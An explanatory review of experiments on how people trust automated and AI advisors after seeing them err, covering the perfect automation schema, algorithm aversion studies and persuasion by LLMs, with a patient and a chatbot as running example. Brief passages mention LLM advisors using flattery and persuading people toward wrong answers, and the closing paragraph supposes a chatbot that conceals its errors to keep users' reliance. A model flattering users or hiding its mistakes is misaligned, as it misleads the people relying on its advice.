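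Users can learn from this kind of explanation why an aid makes errors, but not how often. It helps them identify doubtful answers only if they can recognise the conditions that cause errors. A student who knew that shadows caused errors could check photographs with trees more carefully, although three-quarters of a second leaves little time to do so. It would be more useful to her if the aid expressed uncertainty only about its doubtful answers.

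*Perfection Not Required?* (2021), a paper on AI tools for programmers, cites the 2003 result alongside a similar one by Ehrlich and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation when it came with a good reason. Both kinds of explanation made people more willing to follow bad advice, even though Ehrlich's supported the recommendation and Dzindolet's explained why the aid might fail. People may be responding to a sensible explanation without asking whether it gives them reason to rely on the machine.

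Telling people how the aid has actually performed is a more direct remedy. In another experiment with the soldier photographs, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce gave students feedback on the detector's superior performance after each photograph, at the end, or both. The feedback made students less likely to reject the detector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for automation bias, and notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

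### Turning the schema into a questionnaire

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the schema to explain a pattern across groups of students. If it is a real belief, some people should hold it more strongly than others, and those people should lose the most trust when a machine makes a mistake. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) presented the first questionnaire for testing this.

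They divided the schema into two parts, high expectations and all-or-none thinking. Questionnaire items on high expectations include "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." Those on all-or-none thinking include "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." In two studies, participants answered the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported how much they trusted them.

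The two parts were only weakly correlated, at 0.05 and 0.38 in the two samples. Only all-or-none thinking was associated with larger drops in trust after errors. Merritt and colleagues concluded that all-or-none thinking might represent the schema best, and that the two parts were probably separate beliefs.

This result does not fit the original explanation well. If high expectations make errors conspicuous, the people who expect the most should be the most disappointed, but the questionnaire did not show this. Trust fell furthest among people who thought a machine either works or doesn't. In terms of attribution theory, they treat an error as a sign of a lasting internal fault, a conclusion few patients would draw about their doctor from one wrong diagnosis. If a chatbot said "I was wrong earlier", these people could take it as a report of a breakdown. An advance explanation might help because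 it gives them another way to understand an error.

Three later studies seemed to find the opposite. In two, people worked with a robot in a simulator. In the third, F-16 pilots answered questions about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. In all three, people with high expectations trusted the machine more, while all-or-none thinking was unrelated to trust.

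These findings conflict less than they appear to, because how much a person trusts a machine is different from how much that trust falls after an error. Someone can trust a collision avoidance system completely while it works and abandon it the first time it fails. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) mentions a pilot who said that a single mistake by such a system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. This all-or-none thinking need not lower a pilot's trust in a system that hasn't yet made a mistake.

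High expectations may also be little more than a general willingness to trust machines. For *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) surveyed 475 people recruited online and found a correlation of 0.35 between high expectations and a general tendency to trust machines. All-or-none thinking had almost no relation to that tendency (−0.04). People who trust machines in general may well also trust a particular robot or safety system.

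The questionnaire worked poorly in that survey. The correlation between its two parts was 0.60, much higher than in 2015, and the items within each part were not very consistent with one another. The two beliefs may therefore be less distinct than the first results suggested. In *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023) wrote new items that were more consistent. But the new questionnaire was about as good as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use.

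Respondents to the 2019 survey tended to trust machines but, on average, did not expect them to be flawless. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 2.65 for high expectations (the belief that machines are always accurate) and 2.70 for all-or-none thinking (the belief that a machine that makes one error is broken). Both averages are slightly below the neutral 3. Their general tendency to trust machines averaged 3.92.

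The soldier experiments support a more modest claim than the name of the schema implies. Students who predicted that the machine would make 14 errors did not expect perfection, but they did expect it to make less than a third as many errors as a person. The evidence for even this claim comes from one kind of task, spotting a figure in a photograph. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledged that earlier research, including a 1973 study, had found that people initially had negative expectations of automation.

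Some later papers nevertheless present the stronger claim as settled. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* asserts that people commonly assume machines are perfect until they learn otherwise, and cites the many ChatGPT users who trusted output that contained made-up references. But people can accept a reference without believing that its source never errs. They may find checking tedious, or assume that this particular answer is right.

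High expectations could even have the opposite effect from the one the schema predicts. In the 2019 survey, people with higher expectations said they would monitor an automated system less closely in imagined situations such as riding in a self-driving car (a correlation of −0.25). People who seldom check a machine will miss many of its errors, including ones that would have shocked them. The soldier experiments avoided this problem when students received a count of the aid's errors. A chatbot's users usually have no such count, so they may first learn of an error when the chatbot admits it, and any disappointment would begin then.

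## The forecasting experiments: abandoning an algorithm after it errs

Dzindolet and colleagues inferred from students' choices that people judge a machine's errors harshly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this idea more directly by controlling whose errors people saw. Across five studies, 2,367 participants decided whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus pay.

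Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to explain why people often prefer human forecasts to those of statistical formulas, which are usually more accurate. An earlier review of 136 studies on health and behaviour found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The researchers suspected that people's preference depends on experience. They suggested that a driver who picks a slow route herself will shrug it off, but may stop trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake.

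### Betting on a model or a person

In three of the studies, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. For each of a series of real past applicants, they saw eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

The first study randomly divided 361 people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten more applicants. They earned $1 for each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

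Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, used a different task. Participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of airline passengers departing from them, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. They saw or made ten practice forecasts, then bet on a single forecast worth up to $1.

The model was more accurate than people in both tasks. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the business-school task and almost twice as large in the airline task (about 8.3 ranks, compared with 4.4). Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters' results, 610 saw the model do better.

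Seeing the model's forecasts nonetheless made people less likely to bet on it. *Reproducing the original findings*, part of a teaching guide on replication, uses the original data to count the choices in the larger airline study again. The table shows these counts alongside the participants' confidence ratings, which ran from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| Practice forecasts seen | Chose the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
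|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Overall, 57% of the people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. The drop was similar in the smaller airline study and larger in the first business-school study. Seeing their own errors did not reliably change people's choices.

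In the airline studies, seeing the model err changed the choice of about 14 people in 100, and more than 40% still bet on it, so "abandoning" is a strong word for what happened. The model would have earned participants an average of $0.49, compared with $0.30 for their own forecasts, so those who switched gave up some money. The share betting on the model also fell among people who had seen it beat the human, although in the smaller airline study this drop could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

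### How much of the lost confidence the model deserved

Some of the drop in confidence corrected an overestimate. In the opening study, people who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but it did so about 18% of the time. People who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%, which was still too high but much closer.

People were also too optimistic in the airline task. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17, but the model got 6 and people got 2. Estimates for the model fell to 15 after people watched it forecast, and their estimates for themselves fell to 8 after they practised. Both estimates fell by about half, so on this measure participants lost about as much confidence in themselves as in the model.

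People who had seen both forecasters were less even-handed about the size of the errors. They correctly guessed that their own forecasts were off by 8.3 ranks on average, but they guessed 6.5 for the model's, when the true figure was 4.4. Even by these guesses the model was more accurate, yet 58% of the group bet on their own forecasts.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so human judgment seems to be the default. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst later proposed that people judge an algorithm by whether it will meet some performance goal rather than whether it will beat a human. In one study, participants who learned that the algorithm usually missed their goal kept to their own forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. If he is right, an error would count against the model because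 it shows the model missing a target, and people don't check whether the human can reach that target.

The ratings call for some caution because participants gave them after choosing. Someone who had just chosen her own forecasts over the model's might have rated the model lower to justify that choice.

People may also forgive themselves more easily than they forgive others. If so, how they compare themselves with a model would be a poor guide to how they compare a doctor with a chatbot. The last study addressed this by pairing each of 354 people with a participant from the opening study and letting them bet on that person or the model. As before, seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to choose it. Confidence in the human fell from 3.11 to 2.79 among people who saw only the human's forecasts, and confidence in the model fell from 3.30 to 2.86 among those who saw only the model's.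 These drops are much closer to each other than in the opening study, where people's confidence in the model fell by 0.55 and their confidence in themselves by 0.23.

The gap remained when people saw both forecasters. They rated the model 0.43 lower, and the other person only 0.14 lower, than people who had seen neither. The other person was a fellow participant with no special knowledge, so these studies did not show how people would treat an expert.

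### Who can learn from a mistake

In four of the studies, participants compared the model with the human on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). They rated the human better at learning from mistakes (averages of 3.67 to 3.91) and at improving with practice (3.63 to 3.85). They rated the model better at weighing information consistently (2.05 to 2.49) and at avoiding obvious mistakes (2.55 to 2.68).

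In Weiner's terms, participants attributed the model's errors to a stable cause and the human's errors to one that could change. They were right about the model, which was a fixed formula, but they overestimated how much people would improve. In a business-school study, all 206 participants practised by making 15 forecasts with feedback, yet their average error barely fell, from 29.1 percentiles during practice to 28.6 in the paid round.

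Dietvorst and colleagues asked these questions only as exploration and did not test whether the belief about learning caused the choices. They suggested that people might accept algorithms more readily if they thought algorithms could learn. Other researchers have since tested this idea with machines that visibly improve.

### One bad forecast about operating rooms

*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) compared a machine advisor with a human expert. Participants made 14 forecasts for scheduling hospital operating rooms, a task they had never done before. Each received advice from either an "advanced computer system" or "a person experienced in operating room management". On the seventh trial, the advice was bad.

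Participants did not use the human's advice more than the computer's overall. The only significant differences appeared after the bad advice, when participants reduced their use of the computer's advice more. In a press release about the experiment, *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor once given bad advice* (2016), Prahl concludes that "all the automation has to do is err once". The release says participants "rapidly abandoned" the computer and ignored its advice on later trials, but treated the human far more leniently.

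That is probably too strong. Prahl's 2018 dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine*, which includes this experiment, reports more cautiously that people judged automated advisors more harshly than human ones after bad advice. The experiment also had only seven trials after the error, too few to show whether people would eventually have come back to the computer.

Even so, of the early experiments, this one most resembles the case of the doctor and the chatbot. The human advisor was supposed to have relevant experience, and participants were judging someone other than themselves, so favoring their own forecasts cannot explain why they forgave the human. Prahl also found that the tendency to judge machines more harshly than humans was stronger when an automated advisor replaced a human one. A patient whose clinic replaced her doctor with a chatbot might therefore be less forgiving than someone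 who had used the chatbot from the start.

### A visible error without an admission

Neither the model nor the computer system admitted anything. In the business-school and airline studies, participants discovered the errors because the experimenters showed them the true results. These experiments therefore measured how much seeing a machine's errors reduces people's reliance on it, but did not test how an admission would change that effect.

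How much admitting an error reduces trust in a chatbot depends on what the user already knows. If the patient's rash has spread and she can see that the chatbot was wrong to call it an allergy, she already trusts it less. Saying "I was wrong earlier" can then only lessen or add to that loss of trust.

If the patient would never have noticed the chatbot's error, the admission reveals it. The patient then becomes less willing to use the chatbot, as after any visible error, though the admission may lessen or add to this effect. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be "much more willing to use algorithms when they do not see algorithms err".

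The model's forecasts also included no statement of uncertainty. Each was a single number, although the average error was more than 20 percentiles. A range reflecting that error would have shown people at the outset how hard the task was. It might have made later errors less surprising, or driven people away before the first forecast.

### More reliance before the first error

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that participants favored algorithms when they had not seen one make mistakes. This contradicts the common reading of "algorithm aversion" as a general dislike of algorithms.

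In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds as advice, and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. The algorithm also had more influence when participants forecast the popularity of songs (0.37 compared with 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 compared with 0.26).

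Even specialists did not expect this result. The 119 researchers who predicted the outcome of the attraction experiment thought, on average, that human advice would have more influence than algorithmic advice, by 0.14.

Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task, without showing participants anyone's forecasts. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. Some of what looks like aversion to machines therefore comes from people's high opinion of their own judgment.

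Logg and colleagues note that their results fit the 2015 studies, in which people who had not yet seen the model's errors either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. On this reading, people start out relying on algorithms at least as much as on other people, and seeing errors removes that advantage. The expectation-violation view predicts this pattern. But anyone who starts with an inflated opinion of an advisor will lower it after seeing the advisor's record, so the pattern alone doesn't show that people hold machines to a stricter standard.

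Logg's human advisors were mostly ordinary people, so an algorithm might not have the same advantage over a doctor. Not everyone preferred algorithms, either. In another experiment, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who received the algorithm's advice.

### Uncertain tasks and the hope of a perfect answer

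Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later proposed that people avoid algorithms mainly in domains where nobody can forecast well. They reported nine studies with 4,820 participants in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*. "Diminishing sensitivity" means each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between misses of 10 and 12.

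A simple formula shows how this could favour humans. Suppose the disappointment from a forecast equals the square root of its error. A model that always misses by 4 causes a disappointment of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 the other half has a larger average error, 4.5, but causes an average disappointment of only 1.5. Someone who minimised disappointment would choose the person and get worse forecasts on average.

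According to Chicago Booth, participants in one experiment paid more for a model with a better chance of being perfect, even though its average performance and expected earnings were no higher. In other experiments, the researchers made outcomes harder to predict. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but participants chose their own forecasts more often as uncertainty grew. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

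The hope of a perfect human forecast does not easily explain the 2015 results. In the larger airline study, people in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Even among people who thought so, 63% of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

If Dietvorst and Bharti are right about other cases, even an accurate hedge could make people less willing to rely on a machine. A patient who hears from a chatbot that there is a 70% chance of an allergy knows the chatbot may well be wrong, and might prefer a doctor who has not yet given an answer and could still get it exactly right.

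### Expectations and control

A machine's errors may also anger people for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, gave 541 American adults a short story in which either a patient died after brain surgery or a jury ruled against the reader in a lawsuit over stolen savings. The surgeon or jury was either human or an AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers rated the fairness of what had happened at 2.72 with humans and 2.28 with AI.

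Jones-Jang and Park proposed that two beliefs have opposite effects on how people judge an AI's failure. People expect an AI to perform consistently, so its failure disappoints them more. But they also think an AI has less control over the outcome than a human, which makes them more lenient. The study's analysis supported both ideas. Lower ratings of consistency reduced the AI's fairness score by 0.10, and lower ratings of control raised it by 0.03.

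Together these account for only 0.07 of the total difference of 0.44, so most of the harshness toward the AI had some other source. Part of it may have come from the stories, which described the human surgeon as a veteran with a Harvard degree and the AI only as "an AI Robot Doctor". Readers also had to rate consistency after hearing about a single operation.

A second experiment, with 599 people, varied how surprising the bad outcome was. In one story, experts had put an applicant's chance of getting a job at either 97% or 50%, and then a human or an AI interviewer turned the applicant down. Readers judged the human and the AI about equally when the chance had been 50%, but judged the AI more harshly than the human when it had been 97%. Jones-Jang and Park concluded that violated expectations matter only for AI. However, the percentages described the applicant's prospects and did not measure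 how often the interviewer made good decisions.

They suggest that telling people that an AI can err might reduce the aversion, but they did not test this. They measured fairness, and a patient might think a chatbot's mistake unfair but still ask it for advice the next day.

The user's control also seems to matter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. How much they could adjust them made little difference. Having some control also left people more satisfied and more likely to believe the algorithm was superior. A chatbot that says "I'm not sure" may similarly leave the final judgment to the user, which could make the admission easier to accept.

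### Replications and ways to remove the effect

A 2021 study by Jung and Seiter directly replicated the larger airline study and found an effect of similar size, about 14 percentage points. *Replication report resources*, from the same teaching guide as the recount, describes it as the only published replication of that study.

The aversion does not always appear. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to economic questions with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and they did not systematically favour the human answers. This counts against a general dislike of algorithms, but it doesn't contradict the 2015 studies, where the aversion came from seeing a forecaster's record of errors.

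The size of the errors matters too. A working paper on when people abandon AI after seeing it err, also called *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, reports that the aversion disappeared as the AI's displayed error became smaller or the human's became larger. In the 2015 studies, the aversion persisted even when the model had about half the human's error. Dietvorst and colleagues had expected that some level of superiority would prevent it.

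People may also need help comparing the two forecasters' records. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025) found that guidance showing the accuracy of both kinds of forecast could eliminate the effects of feedback on people's choices. Participants in the 2015 studies who watched both forecasters had to work out for themselves, from 10 or 15 pairs of errors, which had done better.

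## The same record of errors from an AI and from a person

After one bad recommendation, participants in Prahl and Van Swol's study reduced their reliance on a computer's advice more than on a human expert's. Rieger and colleagues looked for the same effect in three online experiments and did not find it. One error reduced trust in the human and the machine by about the same amount, but people trusted the machine less whether or not it had made an error.

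### One bad recommendation in ten

In each experiment, people made ten decisions after seeing an advisor's recommendation. In the first, they decided whether loan applicants should get all, part or none of the money they requested. In the second, they estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was bright enough to be possibly malignant. The third used almost the same visual task, but the images represented containers of a reactive mineral at a chemical plant.

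Some participants read that their advisor was an AI based on neural networks. Others read that it was an established decision-support system, a program that followed a fixed algorithm, or a colleague with considerable experience of such cases. Everyone read that the advisor was more than 90% reliable.

For half of the participants, all ten recommendations were correct. For the rest, the seventh was plainly wrong. In the loan task, the advisor recommended a full loan for someone with no job and heavy debts. In the X-ray task, it put the suspicious area at 8% when the true figure was 59%. After the tenth decision, participants rated their trust in the advisor from 0 to 100. These averages combine people who saw the error with people who did not:

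| Task | Human expert | AI | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

The error lowered trust from 81.5 to 77.7 in the loan task, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). It lowered trust more clearly in the other two tasks. The loss did not depend significantly on whether a machine or a human expert had given the advice in any of the three tasks. Rieger and colleagues called this pattern the imperfect automation schema, in which people trust machines less than human experts throughout and punish errors by both about equally.

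The participants did not expect any advisor to be perfect, and on average they underestimated good ones. Their advisors were right in at least nine cases out of ten, but the participants put the advisors' reliability at 85% in the loan task, 77% in the X-ray task and 75% in the chemical-plant task.

In the loan task, people reported more trust in the human, even though they thought the human no more reliable than the machines and followed the human's recommendations no more closely. It is unclear what this extra trust consisted of. *Trust towards human vs. automated agents* (Roesler, Rieger and Manzey, 2022) used a questionnaire to measure several aspects of trust separately, including performance, usefulness and transparency. Among 181 people, having a human advisor instead of a decision-support system mostly affected the performance ratings. If the gap in trust is mainly about competence,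 an admission that makes a chatbot seem more honest might do little to close it.

### How much weight the null result can bear

The experiments were not very sensitive to differences in forgiveness. The statistics for the X-ray task imply that trust ratings within a group had a standard deviation of about 20 points, and each combination of advisor and failure had roughly 45 people. If the error had lowered trust in the AI by 10 points more than trust in the human, the experiment would more likely than not have failed to detect the difference. A difference that large would probably have appeared in at least one of the three tasks, but a smaller one could have gone undetected in all of them.

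The timing of the ratings may also have hidden a difference. Participants rated the advisor only after three correct recommendations had followed the wrong one, so trust in the AI could have dropped sharply and partly recovered by then. Rieger and colleagues also excluded 77 people who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, because it was unclear whether they trusted the advisor too much or weren't paying attention. If more of them had one kind of advisor than another, excluding them would distort the comparison.

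Rieger, Kugler and colleagues dealt with the timing in a later experiment, *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, by giving each participant a period of perfect advice, then one with failures, then another of perfect advice. They again used a simulated X-ray task, and they described the advisor as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust fell when the advice became unreliable and recovered when it improved, and people forgave all three advisors to about the same degree.

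*Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, defines recovery as trust building back up slowly over a number of correct recommendations. The advisors in these experiments regained trust just by being right again, without apologising or explaining. To help, an admission would therefore have to speed up a recovery that good advice produces anyway.

Another research group found a similar pattern with a different kind of fault. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023) reports two experiments, with 170 and 154 participants, that compared automated, human and combined support for choosing job candidates and awarding bonuses. Some participants saw a shortlist of mostly men, which suggested unfair bias. Participants trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones, but they did not judge the suspicious shortlist differently based on who or what produced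 it.

### Advising and being assessed

Participants in the first three experiments played professionals who received advice. Rieger and colleagues also asked them to imagine being the person judged, such as the loan applicant, and to say whether they would want this kind of advisor alone to judge them. In the loan task, the order of the advisors reversed, with averages of 3.9 for the decision-support system, 3.7 for the AI and 2.8 for the human on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

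Rieger and colleagues suggest that people being judged care more about consistency and freedom from bias. The reversal was less complete in the X-ray task, where people preferred the decision-support system (3.1) to the human (2.2) but did not reliably prefer the AI (2.4) to the human. None of these averages reached the middle of the scale, so people were reluctant to leave the judgment to any single advisor.

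The professionals in the table trusted the human expert much more than the AI. A patient who describes her rash might not show the same pattern, because she is both asking for advice and being assessed.

### Conversations with a chatbot or a stranger

The human in Rieger's experiments was a description on a screen, but Jones and colleagues used real people in the last of their four experiments. The advisor was either another participant or GPT-5, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI. Advisors and decision-makers exchanged text messages for up to five minutes on each question. The human advisors had no special knowledge. They had taken the same quiz as the decision-makers, and the experimenters gave them an answer to argue for, which contradicted their own answer 48% of the time.

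The decision-makers were American adults recruited online, and 263 of them completed the final discussion. Each discussed with an advisor five questions that they had answered with about 90% confidence on average. In the first four discussions, the advisor argued for the right answer either every time or half the time, and the screen showed the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, the advisor always disagreed with the decision-maker and was equally likely to be right or wrong.

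Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the LLM 83% of the time and with the human advisor 65% of the time. The results for the fifth question show how much the advisor's record mattered:

| Record on the first four questions | Agreed with the LLM | Agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

An imperfect record was associated with a drop of 35 percentage points for the LLM and 6 points for the human advisors, though the human drop could easily be due to chance. At first sight, this supports the expectation-violation view, since errors seem to have counted far more against the LLM.

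On the first question, before the LLMs had a record, those that would go on to be right half the time persuaded 74% of the people who disagreed with them. From there, agreement rose to 90% for LLMs with a perfect record and fell to 55% for those with a mixed one. People therefore gave the LLM more credit for being right as well as more blame for being wrong, whereas the expectation-violation view predicts only the blame. The evidence for the credit is weaker, because the rise was no longer statistically significant when Jones and colleagues used a different baseline.

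Human advisors started at 50% and stayed near it, whatever their record. One explanation Jones and colleagues offer is that people may think an LLM behaves more consistently than a person, so its past seems a better guide to its future. In Weiner's terms, people would be treating the causes of an LLM's successes and failures as more stable.

The other explanation is that the human advisors argued badly even when they were right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they were defending the correct answer, compared with about 5% for the LLM. One wrote that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". A decision-maker who learned that this advisor had been right would still have little reason to believe the advisor's next argument. A doctor who knows her subject would not have this problem, so her record might count for much more.

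### Who people thought they were talking to

Jones and colleagues called every advisor "an advisor" and did not tell people whether it was a human or a machine. Of those who had talked to the LLM, 94% guessed that it was an AI, but so did 53% of those who had talked to a person, which is about what chance would give. The figures for human advisors therefore show how people reacted to a human's errors, but not how they react when they believe the advisor is human.

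The LLM's messages were also longer, typically 237 characters compared with 56 for the human ones, and they contained more mathematics and more flattery. Any of these differences could have made the LLM more persuasive.

Another experiment suggests that the messages mattered more than the belief that a machine had written them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) plots data from Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, who gave people identical advice and attributed it either to a human or to an AI. People changed their minds by similar amounts in both cases. But these data cover only single pieces of advice, and people could respond alike to a doctor's and a chatbot's first answer and still react differently to a series of mistakes.

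None of Jones's advisors had to admit an error, and the instructions for the LLM in the first experiment forbade it to change its assigned answer. In the first three experiments, which used the older model GPT-4.5, some LLMs conceded anyway. When an LLM and a participant initially disagreed, the participant adopted the LLM's assigned answer 71% of the time if the LLM kept defending it and 8% of the time if the LLM conceded.

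That drop mostly reflects how the experimenters measured persuasion, rather than a penalty for retracting a claim. They counted a participant as unpersuaded if she kept her own answer after the LLM switched to it, even though the two now agreed. She may well have trusted the LLM more for changing its mind. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 gave in during none of its 702 conversations, while human advisors did so in 39 of 614, so we can learn even less from that experiment about how a machine's retractions compare with a person's.

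### How the two sets of results could fit together

Rieger found that people trusted human experts more than machines and punished one error equally. Jones found that an LLM persuaded people more than a human did, and that its record mattered more. The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Rieger and colleagues' first three experiments | Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment |
|---|---|---|
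| Human advisor | An experienced colleague | Another participant |
| Difference between human and machine | The description only | The messages, with no description |
| Errors | None or one in ten | None or two in four |
| How people learned of errors | They had to notice | The screen showed the correct answer |
| Main measure | Ratings of trust | Agreement with the advisor |

The human's expertise can explain why the machine came second in one case and first in the other. In Rieger's later experiment, the AI came between the expert and the novice. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a fake news article a human had written. The students relied more on ChatGPT and on language experts than on other students. Dzindolet's soldier experiments also fit this order, because the human aid was a previous participant, and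 students expected that person to make over three times as many errors as the machine.

Expertise does not easily explain why people react differently to errors from an AI and from a person. People in Rieger's later experiment forgave the AI and the novice equally, so replacing an expert with a novice is not enough to produce Jones's result. Prahl and Van Swol's human advisor supposedly had relevant experience, yet their participants punished the machine more.

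The number of errors may matter more. An advisor that is wrong once in ten cases still performs close to what Rieger's participants were told to expect, so they could dismiss the error as a slip. An LLM that is wrong in two of four cases does no better than a coin flip. People may react similarly to a single error from a person or a machine, but more strongly to a machine when the errors form a pattern. Neither research group tested this by varying the number of errors for both kinds of advisor.

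People's ratings of advisors can also differ from their behaviour. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants knew that the human and algorithmic recommendations were equally accurate. When they had to delegate the decision, they chose the algorithm in 66% of cases. They also followed its recommendations more closely than the human's, although the two were almost always identical. A person might say she trusts doctors more and still do what the chatbot suggests. But this cannot explain the whole conflict, because Jones's participants also rated the LLM as more reliable than the human advisors.

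When the studies were run may also matter. Rieger and colleagues recruited participants for their first three experiments between November 2020 and April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Most of them had to imagine an AI advisor, whereas many of Jones's participants had probably used one.

### When nobody points out the errors

Participants in Jones's fourth experiment learned the correct answer after every discussion. People using chatbots in everyday life often don't, because they ask about things they do not know, and advice about a diet or a career may take years to prove right or wrong.

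In the first two experiments, the LLM's record affected students' choices much more when they learned the correct answer after each discussion. With this feedback, 95% switched to the LLM's answer on the last question if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, about 90% switched whatever the LLM's record. The third experiment, which randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, confirmed the difference.

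Feedback reduced reliance on the always-wrong LLM, but 61% is still high for an advisor that had just been wrong four times in a row. Students were very unsure of their own answers to that last question, and many may have thought a poor advisor was better than none. In the third experiment, where students were almost certain of a correct answer, far fewer gave it up.

The students without feedback had some ability to recognize bad arguments. In the second experiment, they had answered the first four questions confidently. When they and the LLM disagreed on these, the always-right LLM persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53% of the time. Yet on the last question, students with the always-wrong LLM deferred to it as readily as others did to the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that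 the LLM was unreliable.

This resistance depends on already knowing the answer. In Jones and colleagues' pooled data from all four experiments, LLMs did about 17 percentage points better with true claims than with false ones among people who had been 90% confident, but only about 1 point better among people who had been 50% confident. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The questions were deliberately tricky, so people would probably do better on everyday ones.

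Professionals can do more of the checking themselves. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants rated wrong AI recommendations much less trustworthy than correct ones before they learned which were which. Trust declined over the study in one series of cases but stayed fairly stable in the other, so spotting a dubious recommendation does not always make people warier of the next one.

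Experts don't always correct errors, either. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had made the error. This result is the opposite of what algorithm aversion would lead us to expect.

A surprising answer might also change how much a user trusts a chatbot. If she thinks her rash is trivial and the chatbot calls it an emergency, she could doubt the chatbot or doubt herself. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 89 people who estimated the proportion of coloured dots in a display and then saw a machine's estimate. Some participants trusted distant advice more or less than advice close to their own, but the most common response was to average the two estimates in the same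 way however far apart they were.

People might be more careful when an error has consequences for them. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which some people had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. Without rewards for accuracy, those with the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. When the experimenters rewarded accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. A patient worried about her health may therefore be harder to mislead than a student taking a quiz for course credit.

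### What an admission could add

If the patient cannot check the diagnosis, "I was wrong earlier" may be her only sign of an error. It would give her the kind of information that Jones's participants got from the screen, but the screen was an independent authority, while the admission comes from the advisor whose reliability is in question. Jones and colleagues did not test feedback from a source that people cannot fully trust.

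If people took an admission of error as seriously as feedback, a frequently wrong chatbot that admitted its errors would lose influence, while an equally inaccurate one that didn't admit them would lose almost none. A company that judged them by how often users followed their advice would prefer the second chatbot, even though users would be better off with the first because they would follow less of its bad advice.

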